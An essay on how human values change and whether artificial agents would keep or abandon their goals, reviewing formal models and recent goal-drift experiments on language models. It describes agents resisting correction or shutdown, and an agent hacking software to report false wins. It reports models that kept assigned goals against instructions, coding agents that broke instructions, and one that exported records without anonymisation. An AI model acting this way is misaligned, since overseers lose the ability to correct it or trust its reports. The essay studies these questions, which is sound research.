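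Moral realists hold that some facts give us reasons regardless of what we want. Derek Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that everyone has a reason to avoid future agony, so he thought it irrational for a man not to mind pain on future Tuesdays. In *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's principle that one individual's good matters no more than another's from an impartial point of view. They think careful reflection shows the principle to be true, and that evolution is unlikely to have given us this belief because it would favour concern for relatives and allies. But Singer's own earlier account offers another source for the belief, since people who constantly have to justify themselves to one another might come to value impartiality without perceiving any truth.

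Realists often compare reasons for action with reasons for belief. An X-ray gives a man reason to believe his leg is broken, even if he wishes it weren't. A stranger's pain may give him a reason to help in the same way. Followers of Williams can answer that belief aims at truth, while action aims at something the agent wants. The dispute is still open. In *Recent Work on Internal and External Reasons*, Brunero finds that none of the newer arguments he examines gives sufficient reason to accept Williams's side.

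A case of a person who lacked a concern altogether, acquired it through reflection, and kept it without encouragement from anyone else would be evidence for the realists. Many such cases, in which people with very different starting values reached the same new value, would be stronger evidence.

Even religious conversion can draw on values a person already holds. In *The Nature and Rationality of Conversion*, Faulkner (2019) defines conversion as a move to a new way of thinking whose judgements the person, using the old one, could neither see to be true nor reach by reasoning. His clearest example is Saul, who was on his way to arrest followers of Jesus when a light blinded him and he heard Jesus speak. But Saul was already devoted to God. As he understood it, he had learned who Jesus was, and he then served the same God in a different way.

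As Faulkner explains, the philosopher John McDowell thinks that moral understanding can also require something like a conversion. On this view, a man who thinks only of his own advantage can't argue his way from there to what friendship demands, and has to come to see the situation differently. But the followers of Sun Myung Moon also believed that they had come to see the truth, so we can't use that feeling to judge which converts are right.

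### Desires about desires

In 1971 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt showed how people can reject their own desires without appealing to any moral truth. He compared two drug addicts who both want the drug, but one hates his craving and wants not to act on it, while the other is glad to have it. A desire about one's own desires is called a *second-order desire*. The Parkinson's patients differed in the same way, since some hated their urge to gamble and others enjoyed it.

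People judge their own values partly by their second-order desires, but those desires can change too. The patient who enjoys gambling may once have wanted to be a careful man, and the drug may have removed that wish along with his caution.

A second-order desire isn't enough to create a new value. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of *Aspiration*, Callard (2018) imagines a woman who realises that caring so much about her appearance gets in the way of her commitment to equality. She has changed her mind about what she ought to value, but she may still care about her looks as much as before. Callard adds that people can endorse only what they already value, so endorsement can't create new values.

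### Aspiration

If endorsement can't produce new values, it's hard to see how people could ever give themselves any. Callard adapts a dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If a new value follows from a person's old ones, they have only worked out what they were already committed to. If it doesn't, they got it by luck or from other people and did not create it themselves.

Callard's solution is that people can be guided by a value they don't yet have. In her example, a music student wants to love music but can't say what is so good about it, and she promises herself chocolate to get through a symphony. She also wants a good grade, but would refuse any way of getting one that didn't help her appreciate music. Callard calls the student's reason *proleptic*, or anticipatory. It rests partly on what she wants now and partly on the love of music she hopes to have. In *Proleptic Reasons*,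 Callard (2016) concludes that such reasons are not internal, because learning to value something new can't be a way of satisfying the values one already has.

Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, thinks ordinary reasons are enough. He used to hate running but wanted to enjoy it, because he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and facing a challenge. As he kept running, it became easier and he discovered pleasures he hadn't noticed, such as making himself keep going despite the pain. Eventually he loved running for its own sake. He had ordinary reasons to run at every stage, though those reasons changed as he changed. The music student can likewise point to people she respects who love music, and say that she wants to understand why.

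Katsafanas seems right about how people begin. Admiration for a teacher is the kind of thing Williams includes in the motivational set. But neither the liking for fresh air nor the student's admiration implied the value that came later. She could have admired the same teacher, done the same exercises and finished the course bored. Her new value depended on what she heard when she listened, and no earlier value determined that.

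Aspiration is therefore a counterexample to the strict version of the prior-standards view but fits the loose one. It gives little support to the idea that people change their values through moral insight, since a boy who admires the local gangsters can learn to love their way of life by much the same steps.

### Huckleberry Finn

People can also change for the better in ways their own standards condemn. In Mark Twain's Adventures of Huckleberry Finn, Huck, a white boy from Missouri, travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim is robbing Jim's owner, and he sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. When two slave hunters ask whether the man on the raft is black or white, Huck answers "He's white", and then despises himself for his weakness.

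Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, points out that all of Huck's reasons favour betraying Jim, but Huck follows his feeling for a friend instead. If he had been better at acting on his principles, Jim would have gone back to slavery. Bennett contrasts him with Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, who spoke of the murder of the Jews as a hard duty that he and his men had to carry out despite their human sympathies. Bennett doesn't think people should always follow their sympathies, but he thinks they should check their principles against them. He suggests that the poet Wilfred Owen did something like this when the First World War turned him from an enthusiastic soldier into almost a pacifist.

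In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly gives Huck more credit. She argues that on the raft Huck constantly notices things that show Jim is a person like himself, though he never thinks this through. On her reading, he responds to what makes helping Jim right, which would be a kind of moral insight without reflection.

In *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, Clarke (2020) objects that Bennett and Arpaly neglect the end of the novel. There Huck helps his friend Tom Sawyer keep Jim locked up for three weeks as a game, and they fill his cabin with rats and snakes. Huck also sympathises with the stranger who owns Jim's children and never doubts that slavery is acceptable. When Jim gives up his chance of escape so that a doctor can treat Tom, Huck decides that Jim must be "white inside". He treats Jim as an exception and doesn't change his view of anyone else. Clarke blames this on Huck's decision, after meeting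 the slave hunters, to stop thinking about right and wrong.

Huck is fictional, so he can't show how often people change like this. But his story is believable, and attachment to Jim explains it better than a grasp of human equality does. Williams could say that Huck's affection gave him an internal reason to help Jim, even though Huck didn't recognise it as one. That affection was part of his motivation but not one of his standards, since by his standards he had done wrong. So a change for the better needn't come from intelligence or reflection, although without reflection Huck's change extended only to Jim.

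### The cases against the explanations

In the table, "strong" means that an explanation accounts well for many changes of that kind. "Mixed" means that it has some support, but the evidence is thin or there are good competing explanations. "Absent" means only that there is no good evidence for it so far.

| Kind of change | Prior standards | New information | Social influence | Self-justification | Unreasoned change | Moral insight |
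|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parenthood, migration, war | mixed | mixed | mixed | absent | mixed | absent |
| Brain injury, dopamine drugs | absent | absent | absent | absent | strong | absent |
| Accepting same-sex marriage | mixed | mixed | strong | absent | absent | mixed |
| Responding to an argument | strong | mixed | mixed | absent | absent | absent |
| Turning against slavery | strong | strong | strong | absent | absent | mixed |
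| Wider moral concern in general | strong | mixed | mixed | absent | mixed | mixed |
| Joining a religion | mixed | mixed | strong | absent | absent | absent |
| Leaving a religion or party | strong | strong | mixed | absent | mixed | absent |
| Acting against one's opinions | mixed | absent | absent | mixed | absent | absent |

The evidence for moral insight is "mixed" at best in every case. Where it has some support, standards people already held could explain the same changes, even among the abolitionists who put their judgement of slavery above scripture.

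This leaves moral insight possible but unproven. The explanation that people revise their values by prior standards looks strong partly because it is easy to find a suitable standard afterwards. Hardly anyone recorded these people's values beforehand in enough detail to reveal a change that didn't come from a standard they already held. People must also have got their first standards from somewhere. A moral realist can say that whoever first thought of the Golden Rule saw something true, and nothing in the later history rules that out.

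Standards that most humans share would explain moral convergence at least as well as insight into moral truth would. This weakens Huemer's argument that societies converge on liberal values because those values are roughly true. Nearly everyone dislikes pain, resents being pushed around, loves somebody and expects others to justify what they do. If such people learn more about one another and argue for long enough, their views should move closer together whether or not there is a moral truth to find. They should also keep disagreeing where they weigh the same things differently, as Northern and Southern employers did over a killing for honour. Realists can attribute such disagreements to bias, but the explanation from shared standards predicts them without assuming bias.

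The two explanations make different predictions only about someone who reasons well but lacks the shared standards. Newton, Clarkson and Chambers all started out with many of those standards.

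## How would a goal-directed artificial agent differ from a person?

Every known person who reasons well starts out with at least some of the standards most people share, but somebody might build a machine that reasons well and starts out with none of them. The simplest such machine would have a utility function and nothing else that could count as a value. Whether it would keep that function depends on a design detail that has little to do with its intelligence.

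### Which utility function judges the future?

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical, highly intelligent program that plays chess by typing its moves. It receives a reward after each move, mostly for winning, and its utility function is the size of the reward. But a bug allows it to type a command that replaces this function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible score.

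To decide between plans, the program adds up the utility of every future step. It multiplies later steps by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that they count for less:

value = *u*(step 1) + γ × *u*(step 2) + γ² × *u*(step 3) + …

The formula doesn't specify whether *u* is the function the program has now or the one it will have after the change. It also doesn't specify whether the forecast takes into account that a changed program will play differently. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent by how they answer these questions. A *realistic* agent uses its present function and foresees its changed behaviour. A *hedonistic* agent uses whatever function it will have later (the name doesn't imply that it feels pleasure). An *ignorant* agent uses its present function but assumes that it will go on acting as it does now.

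Suppose the program plays one game a day, a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, and γ is 0.9. A utility of 1 every day would then add up to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10. If the program keeps its goal, it expects to win 60 per cent of its games. If it installs the new function, it will have no reason to play well and expects to win 5 per cent. The three agents value the options as follows:

| Agent | Keep the goal | Install the new function | Decision |
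|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 | Keeps it |
| Hedonistic | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 1 × 10 = 10 | Changes it |
| Ignorant | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | Indifferent |

After the change, the hedonistic program has a perfect score and no longer has any goals related to chess. In the worst case, its only goals would be to survive and to stop anyone from restoring the old function.

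Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts out choosing optimally will never adopt a way of acting that does worse by its original utility function. If the new way did worse after some observation the agent thinks possible, adopting it would lower the expected total utility, so the agent would not have chosen it. The same reasoning applies at every later step. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that such an agent would not change its utility function if it modified itself only for a definite gain. The newer proof also covers agents that settle ties arbitrarily, which can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting their code to run faster. It doesn't rule out other kinds of cheating, and a realistic chess program might still hack the chessboard software to report wins that never happened.

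Everitt and colleagues call the realistic agent's good performance "nearly tautological", because the agent is defined as one that evaluates outcomes by its present utility function. The proof therefore gives no reason to think every intelligent system will be realistic, and a hedonistic agent could be just as good at planning.

People fit neither definition well. In Bostrom's example, someone who has a child expecting to love it later seems to give some weight to future values, as Pettigrew recommends. If the chess program gave a weight *w* to its future function and 1 − *w* to its present one, the change would be worth 0.5 × (1 − *w*) + 10 × *w*, which exceeds 6 only when *w* is above about 0.58. So an agent that gives some weight to its future values can still refuse many changes. But this isn't a good model of moral growth, because the new function's only advantage is that it is easy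 to satisfy.

### Is it a mistake to abandon a goal?

Bostrom's argument for goal preservation assumes that an agent that gave up its goal would be choosing its means badly. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny this. They distinguish *means-rationality*, taking suitable means to one's ends, from *ends-rationality*, choosing ends for good reasons. On their view, an agent is means-irrational only if it fails to take a required means to a goal it has.

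Suppose a robot wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. It will lose this goal overnight unless it presses a button, and it doesn't press it. On Monday it paints, as its goal requires. On Tuesday it no longer has the goal, so it stops. Southan and colleagues conclude that in cases like this the agent never fails to do what its current goal requires.

An obvious objection is that the robot goes wrong on Monday, when it decides not to press the button, because it still has the goal of a blue wall then and pressing the button is necessary to achieve it. Southan and colleagues answer that means-rationality allows an agent to set itself up to fail at a goal if it will no longer have that goal when it fails.

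This answer has an odd consequence for goals about what happens after one's death. Suppose a woman wants her niece to inherit her house but never bothers to sign a will. When the house goes to somebody else, she is dead and has no goals, so she never fails at a goal while she has it. Yet she plainly neglected the means to something she wanted.

The timing argument works better for wants that a person cares about satisfying only if he still has them. A man who plans to eat ice cream tomorrow has no reason to take a pill tonight to keep his taste for it. An artificial agent whose goals were all like this would have little reason to protect them. But an agent that wants a blue wall, or as many paperclips as possible, wants the world to be that way regardless of who will want it later.

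Even if Southan and colleagues are right that an agent can give up its goal without being irrational, that does not give the agent a motive to do so. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine a superintelligent agent whose desires we know nothing about, and found that instrumental rationality favours choices that preserve those desires.

### Can learning about the world undo a goal?

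In the formal models, an agent can learn anything about the world without changing its utility function. In *Fully Autonomous AI*, the philosopher Totschnig (2020) thinks this would not hold for an agent with a general understanding of the world.

His first argument is about what a goal means. Following the philosopher Steve Petersen, he considers a machine that maximises paperclips in a world where no paper is left, nor anyone to clip it. The machine has to decide whether a bent piece of wire is still a paperclip. If it isn't, turning the universe into wire would defeat the machine's purpose. More precise wording doesn't solve the problem, since technical terms depend on theories that may turn out to be false. A machine with a goal about phlogiston, the substance that 18th-century chemists thought escaped from burning things, would have to decide what to do when it learned that phlogiston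 doesn't exist.

If a machine can reinterpret its goal, that is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to determine its behaviour by defining the goal. Reinterpretation can change a goal in any way. For example, a machine that decided paperclips need paper and people might keep a minimal supply of both, in whatever conditions produced the most paperclips.

Totschnig also argues that the agent would question whether its goal is valid. In his view, a general intelligence would understand that a goal gets its authority from some value it serves. It would therefore look for the value behind making paperclips and drop the goal if it found none. Totschnig considers four views of where values come from: objective facts, reason, evolution and the agent's own will. He expects the agent to change its original goal under each of them.

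This argument seems to confuse understanding justification with needing it. An anthropologist can explain why the people she studies avoid a certain food and still eat it herself at home. The realistic chess program would give up chess only if it were already designed to drop goals it couldn't justify, and that design would be a prior standard. Segerdahl (2022) makes a related criticism in discussing Totschnig's article. He thinks writers on the subject aim to project the right human self-image onto future AI, and he asks whether that aim makes sense.

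The computer scientist Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, agrees with Totschnig that artificial agents may well change their goals, but she attributes this to their limitations. No agent can have a perfect model of reality, because the model would have to be as complex as reality. An agent may therefore alter its own utility function through an action whose effects it failed to predict. Agents short of time may also settle for an action that is good enough, and others may prefer a safe option to one with a higher expected utility. Such agents might sometimes even change their utility function deliberately.

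*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) supports her by showing that Everitt and colleagues' result fails for agents with limited rationality. Even rare errors can add up. If an agent has a 1 per cent chance each month of damaging its goal by mistake, and never repairs the damage, the chance that the goal survives ten years is 0.99 to the 120th power, or about 30 per cent.

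Dennis disagrees with Totschnig about what follows from a fixed goal. A machine whose highest goal was to serve humanity might make paperclips until there were enough and then move on to something more useful. Most people would probably call it autonomous, although its highest goal had never changed. (Paperclips were only an instrumental goal for this machine, so its flexibility is no evidence against goal preservation.)

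Dennis also questions Totschnig's assumption that an intelligent agent would acquire its own values, since designers might supply them. Researchers have already proposed an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons, which would veto attacks that break the laws of war. If designers could state human values accurately and make them permanent, they could keep some control over an otherwise flexible agent. She recognises that this condition would be hard to meet.

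### Reflecting by different preferences

In their online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Yudkowsky accept more of the evidence for human value change than defenders of fixed goals usually do. They point out that people who once saw no reason to care about slavery came to care about it, and they regard this as a change in whom people ultimately care about, not just in strategy or prediction. The history of abolition suggests that this concedes too much, since the Quakers and Clarkson mostly applied principles they already had.

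Their main argument doesn't depend on this concession. They think people's values change in messy ways that depend heavily on the order of events. They know several people who trace their adult outlook to one thought they had on a particular day, around age six, and who doubt they would have had the same thought later. Such memories are weak evidence because people freely rewrite their pasts. Brown's view that a lasting abolition movement began only through an unlikely series of events supports the point better.

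Soares and Yudkowsky argue that an AI would also revise itself according to its own preferences, which could be very different from ours. They compare this with evolution, which shaped people to pass on their genes. People who learn about evolution don't usually decide to spend their lives at sperm or egg donor clinics. Similarly, an AI could understand exactly what its makers intended and still not want to become that.

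One example is a machine that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall. If it keeps making bad predictions about biology experiments, it has a reason to correct whatever is causing them, since almost any goal requires accurate predictions. But when it examines its wish for giant cheesecakes, it finds that the wish leads to giant cheesecakes, which is what it wants, so by its own measure it has nothing to correct.

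The two halves of this position are in some tension, because a reflecting mind's early goals are fragile if small accidents can send it almost anywhere, but they should be hard to dislodge if it judges them by those same goals. Soares and Yudkowsky expect an AI's preferences to shift at first and then settle into what philosophers call a *reflective equilibrium*, in which further reflection changes little. The panel studies show that adult values are far more stable than their account of messy change might suggest, but this stability may not carry over to machines, because people can't rewrite their own minds.

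### Which differences matter, and in what direction

The agents in the formal models keep beliefs and values separate. In people the two are mixed, as when someone who drives to the shops grows fond of the drive itself. The artificial agent is therefore less likely to change its final goal, because facts alone can't alter it. Designers could instead build an agent that is uncertain about its utility function and learns more about it, as a diner might be unsure whether the suffering of fish matters. But Everitt and colleagues warn that if learning replaces the utility function with a new one, a realistic agent will have an incentive to modify itself so that it stops learning.

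Feelings also push people to change. Boredom makes them look for something new, and shame makes them care when they fall short of their own standards, as seems to have happened with some of Rokeach's students. A machine without such feelings could detect a conflict between two of its goals and change neither, and it wouldn't get bored with what it liked. But shame also leads people to justify themselves, and a machine that didn't need to think well of itself would lack that motive to defend its past conduct. On balance, lacking these feelings probably makes a machine less likely to change its goals, whether they are good or bad.

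Dependence on others can lead an agent to change its values. Social influence best explains most religious conversions, and a machine that needed nobody's approval would escape it. But a machine that people can switch off still depends on them. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a hypothetical paperclip maximiser whose programmers have become afraid of it. It could promise to look after them, but they would expect it to break the promise once it had nothing to fear. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' wishes, and later makes its code easier for them to check.

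The machine can sometimes serve its old goal better by adopting the divided function. Suppose that it would make 1,000 paperclips with its original function, but there was a 90 per cent chance that the programmers would switch it off before it made any. Its expected output would be 100 paperclips. If it would make 400 with the divided function and face no risk of a shutdown, the change would raise its expected output by 300. This example doesn't contradict the theorem about realistic agents, because Everitt and colleagues assume that the world doesn't react to which utility function an agent has.

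How a machine would change its own goals depends on who has power over it and what they can see of those goals. It could, for example, add a taste for revenge to make its threats believable. Miller and colleagues expect that a machine far more powerful than everyone around it would not need to change its goals. But where many machines of similar power compete for survival, they think almost all of a machine's original goal might be replaced by whatever made others treat it well.

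A machine might also be able to inspect, edit and copy itself, which would make deliberate changes to its values easier and accidental ones rarer. It could immediately delete a value it disapproved of. It could also store a copy of the values it approved of, check itself against the copy every day and repair any difference. People can do very little of this. Julia Wise, for example, could not argue herself out of wanting children.

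A machine could also lose good values that it had only half acquired. Soares and Yudkowsky give the example of curiosity, which people enjoy for its own sake. A machine that had an impulse to explore but no fondness for the impulse might replace it with a calculation of which facts were worth finding out. They think a machine might discard the beginnings of kindness too.

Evolution gave people much of what they reason from, such as a dislike of pain and an attachment to relatives and friends. A commenter in the online discussion *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid* describes ethical reasoning as weighing desires that come from innate instincts, many of them social. People have something to reflect on because thinking about the same situation in different ways can arouse contradictory desires. But the commenter doubts that such reasoning can create entirely new desires. If that is right,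 an agent without those instincts might reflect for just as long and reach different values. Of all the differences, this is the strongest reason to doubt that a machine would arrive at human morality, though it is little evidence about whether the machine would change at all.

### Why trained networks are more like people

The agents in these arguments have an explicit utility function. Nobody writes one into a large language model, a network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the network's outputs score well, and any goals it acquires are spread through the same numbers as its knowledge. The network need not pursue the score used to train it. There may be no clear boundary between its beliefs and its values, so new information or a vivid story might change its goals, as can happen with people.

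The theorem about realistic agents also does not cover changes that somebody else makes to the agent. Developers routinely retrain networks and can alter their goals without the networks choosing the change. In this respect a network is more like a child whose parents are still raising it, or a patient taking a drug that affects the brain, than like the chess program.

Training on human writing makes the difference in evolutionary history matter less. A network may learn many of the standards that evolution and culture gave to people, including the Golden Rule and the habit of answering objections. If those standards guide what it does, it can use them to reflect, and a consistency argument might work on it much as Woolman's worked on the Quakers. But people also wrote defences of slavery, and a network can learn to imitate Fitzhugh's defence as well as Woolman's case against it. A network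 could also predict what a kind person would write without being kind. Only experiments on such models can show how far their behaviour depends on the standards they can describe.

Networks may also resemble people in having mixed motives. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that self-preservation can serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals as a whole. The same is true of goal preservation. For example, a coding assistant might care about both writing correct code and doing what its developers ask. If the developers decided to retrain it to care less about correctness so that it would work faster, resisting would protect the first goal but violate the second.

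Having several goals doesn't by itself make an agent changeable. If the assistant gave each goal a fixed weight, the weighted sum would be a utility function like any other, and a realistic agent would judge the retraining by that sum. Mixed motives matter more when the weights are unsettled, as they seem to be in people. An agent that reflects then has a conflict to resolve, and the result depends on which motives are stronger, as with the two men who disagreed about bullfighting.

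### Drifting from a bad goal and from a good one

Because of these similarities, a trained network seems more likely than the chess program to move away from an arbitrary goal, but the similarities don't show that its new goal would be a good one. Suppose that each year a machine has a 5 per cent chance of swapping its goal for one drawn at random from 1,000 goals, of which 10 are good for people. Over 20 years, a machine that starts with a bad goal has a 0.6 per cent chance of ending up with a good one, while a machine that starts with a good goal has a 64 per cent chance of losing it.

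The numbers are invented. A network that has learned human standards might also be more likely to drift to a goal humans could accept. But a machine whose values changed as people's do could also lose good ones, as the Parkinson's patients who took up gambling did. A machine that craved approval might abandon an honest goal because its users preferred flattery. If it also needed to justify its past conduct, it might come to value flattery for its own sake.

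Totschnig recognises this risk. He thinks people need not fear a machine that makes paperclips for ever, because its general understanding could lead it to give up that goal. For the same reason, he thinks they can't count on a machine to serve them for ever.

The realistic agent has the opposite problem. Everitt and colleagues point out that it would resist correction if its designers gave it the wrong utility function. It would protect a good goal just as firmly, so making it less stable would make a bad goal easier to correct but would also put a good one at risk. To drop bad goals and keep good ones, a machine would need a standard for telling them apart, and its designers would have to get that standard right too.

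## What do language models do when they reflect or rewrite their own instructions?

Researchers have begun to look for human-like changes of value in language models by letting them reflect, arguing with them or putting them under pressure. It is easy to read too much into the results. Language models learn from human writing, so a model that revises a value much as a person would may be imitating the many people who have written about their changes of heart. If a model keeps praising honesty however long it reflects, the whole explanation may be that its developers trained it to act as an assistant with values they chose. A model's behavior may also differ from what it writes about its values.

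The changes also tend to be shallow. These experiments alter only the text a model reads, not its network, so a new conversation without that text starts from the old values.

### Models that write their own instructions

A *system prompt* is the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six models an empty system prompt and the tools to rewrite it. In each round, the model drafted a new version, tested it in conversations with a copy of itself, and then either adopted the draft or declared itself finished. Runs normally ended after 20 versions if the model had not stopped sooner.

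Each run used one of three instructions. Under "freedom" the model had no goal and could use the tools however it liked, or not at all. Under "happiness" it had to make itself happier, and under "improvement" it had to make itself better, in whatever sense it chose. Stroganov ran every model three times with each instruction, which makes 54 runs. The models differed greatly in when they stopped:

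| Model | Runs it declared finished | Average versions adopted per run | Drafts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 2.8 | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 3.0 | 68% |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 12.6 | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 13.7 | 16% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 17.7 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 18.0 | 4% |

GPT-4o therefore finished in only 11 per cent of its runs. Stroganov let one of the unfinished runs continue to 101 versions, and it still had not stopped, though the average in the table counts only the first 20. The instruction also made a difference for some models. Grok-4 always stopped under the freedom and happiness instructions but never under the improvement instruction, where a technical limit cut off its runs after 18 or 19 versions.

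To test whether the changes made under "improvement" had any effect, Stroganov took questions that a model had used in its own tests and generated one answer with the old prompt and one with the new. The same model then judged the two answers without knowing which was which. Stroganov counted a verdict only if it stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped. For GPT-4o, none of the 20 comparisons produced a stable preference. GPT-5.1's new prompts did worse than the old ones in 8 of 18 comparisons and better in 3. Claude Opus's new prompts did better in 7 of 10, but most of those gains came from its first prompt, which replaced an empty one.

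GPT-4o's fiftieth version kept the structure of the forty-ninth and swapped some adjectives, such as "Pioneering" for "Innovative". GPT-4o described a "remarkable evolution" in its note on the change.

Gemini-3 Pro produced something closer to a change of heart. Under the happiness instruction, it gave itself a series of characters, each with a criticism of the last. It replaced the Weaver with the Gardener on the grounds that a tapestry is dead and does not grow, then replaced the Gardener with the Resonator because managing a garden was a burden. A few versions later it returned to the Gardener. Every change came with a reason, but because the model went back to a character it had rejected, the changes can't all have been improvements.

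Honesty, clarity and curiosity each appeared in at least five of every model's nine runs, usually from the first version. No model wrote a prompt that valued deception, power-seeking or harm. The models learned from much the same human writing, and their developers wanted much the same kind of assistant. That could explain the overlap without supposing, as someone who accepts Huemer's argument from convergence might, that six models had found the same moral truths. Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values without letting them rewrite anything. Each model's final prompts matched its own answers better than they matched any other model's, so the models seem mostly to have put into words the values that training had already instilled.

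The study's main limitation is that it measures the wording of prompts, not the models' behavior. Claude Sonnet once cut its prompt to eight words: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The shortened prompt doesn't mention helpfulness, but the model may have been as helpful as before. The study also ran each condition only three times, and the companies may have given their models hidden instructions that affected the results. Other language models did much of the classifying, and Stroganov discloses that Claude, one of the models under study, helped write the paper.

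None of the runs began with a bad goal, either. To test whether reflection corrects arbitrary goals, researchers would have to start a model with one.

### Agents with an assigned goal

Experiments on *goal drift* come a little closer to this, because they give a model a goal and check whether it keeps to it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, made four models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told the model either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. News reports and emails from investors then favoured the opposite goal, though none of them told the model to switch. The score was:

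drift = share of the budget invested in line with the goal without pressure − the same share under pressure

A model that invested 80 per cent in line with its goal when left alone and 60 per cent under pressure would score 0.2.

When the prompt only stated the goal, the models drifted in both directions. Those with the profit goal scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those with the emissions goal between 0.25 and 0.37. Drift fell sharply when the prompt added that this was the model's only goal. Many of the models may therefore have read the emails as information about what the fund really wanted, as a sensible employee might. Emails that appealed to the model's training, for example by explaining how higher profits would help pension funds, also worked better than blunt demands.

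Arike and colleagues also tested whether models would come to treat a means as an end. The models had to pursue profit as a step towards cutting emissions, then switch back to cutting emissions directly. The longer they had pursued profit, the more they drifted from the original goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares, even after 64 rounds, though in the hardest tests it was a little slow to sell the shares it had bought for profit.

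Two further tests suggest that this drift came mostly from the models continuing whatever pattern appeared in their earlier replies. When the researchers replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so the models had not just lost track of a distant instruction. In the other test, the researchers kept the messages the model had received but replaced its replies with gibberish. The more gibberish a model had apparently written, the worse it did afterwards. Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

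At the end of the runs that combined a profit phase with pressure, the researchers asked the models to state their goal. GPT-4o mini usually named a goal close to profit, as Bem's self-perception theory would predict for a person. But a model that predicts text could give the same answer by summarising the transcript.

Newer models resist direct pressure much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the fund experiment with models such as GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found almost no drift from the profit goal in 30 rounds of pressure. But when each model took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, several kept drifting, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across these tests. Some of the others identified the correct goal but didn't fully act on it. In another test, when the researchers replaced the goal in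 the system prompt with its opposite halfway through a run, Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal.

Some of this drift may again be a reasonable response to unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini drifted under a vaguer prompt, but not when it was told explicitly that it had to use the whole budget, including money already invested. A new employee who inherits a colleague's files might also assume that the colleague knew what the boss wanted.

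Menon and colleagues' other setting is more relevant to the idea that intelligent machines will outgrow bad goals. The models had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones in the queue of a simulated emergency room. Messages from the hospital's administration and the deaths of patients pushed them to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models kept putting insured patients first, though Gemini 2.5 Flash and the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 were less consistent. These models had surely read many arguments against letting people die for lack of insurance, but the arguments rarely overrode the assigned goal. The models may have treated the task as a game, since nobody was really dying. Still, if reflection reliably corrected bad goals, this one should have been easy to correct.

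### When code comments appeal to a trained value

The models abandoned instructions more readily in a third set of experiments. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents 12 programming tasks in a row and an instruction that favoured one value over another. In one version, for example, the agents had to pass on users' records without removing their names. Comments in the code argued against the instruction, sometimes by warning that auditors had found a serious breach of privacy law. In the reverse version, the instruction protected privacy and the comments argued that anonymous data was less useful.

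GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 often broke instructions in order to protect privacy, but almost never broke instructions that protected it. They also drifted from convenience towards security. When an instruction favoured speed over security, GPT-5 mini broke it in none of the runs at first, but in all of them by the ninth task. Grok Code Fast 1's only clearly deliberate drift on privacy was away from protecting it, and its messages to the user stated that it was exporting records "without anonymization".

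Habit alone can't explain why GPT-5 mini and Haiku drifted in one direction and not the other. The comments gave reasons, which worked when they appealed to something the model's training had favoured. Woolman's arguments worked on Quakers in much the same way. But the comments also invoked lawyers and auditors, so the effect of argument is hard to separate from that of authority. Saebo and colleagues tested only three pairs of values, all related to safety.

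An instruction in a system prompt is also not a final value. An accountant who refuses to falsify the books puts her existing values ahead of her orders, and the coding agents may have done something similar. Arike and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cover goals from prompts, not goals a model acquired in training.

### Simulated people and real distributions

Social scientists have started to use language models as stand-ins for people, which would be a cheap way to study how values change if the models behaved like the people they represent. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) tested whether they do in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, using about 1,200 characters, each with the background and values of a real respondent to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. The values lay on two scales, one from traditional to secular and the other from survival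 (putting security first) to self-expression. Three models played the characters, who discussed subjects such as the retirement age with one another and kept a memory of each discussion. Each character took part in about six discussions on average.

The characters' values changed little, like those of the adults in the panel studies, but most characters kept values that came from the model rather than the ones they had been assigned. More than half failed to express their assigned values in their first two conversations. After those conversations, by the stricter of two measures, only 1.9 per cent of GPT-4o's characters drifted, 3.9 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's and 6.4 per cent of those played by Gemma, a small open model.

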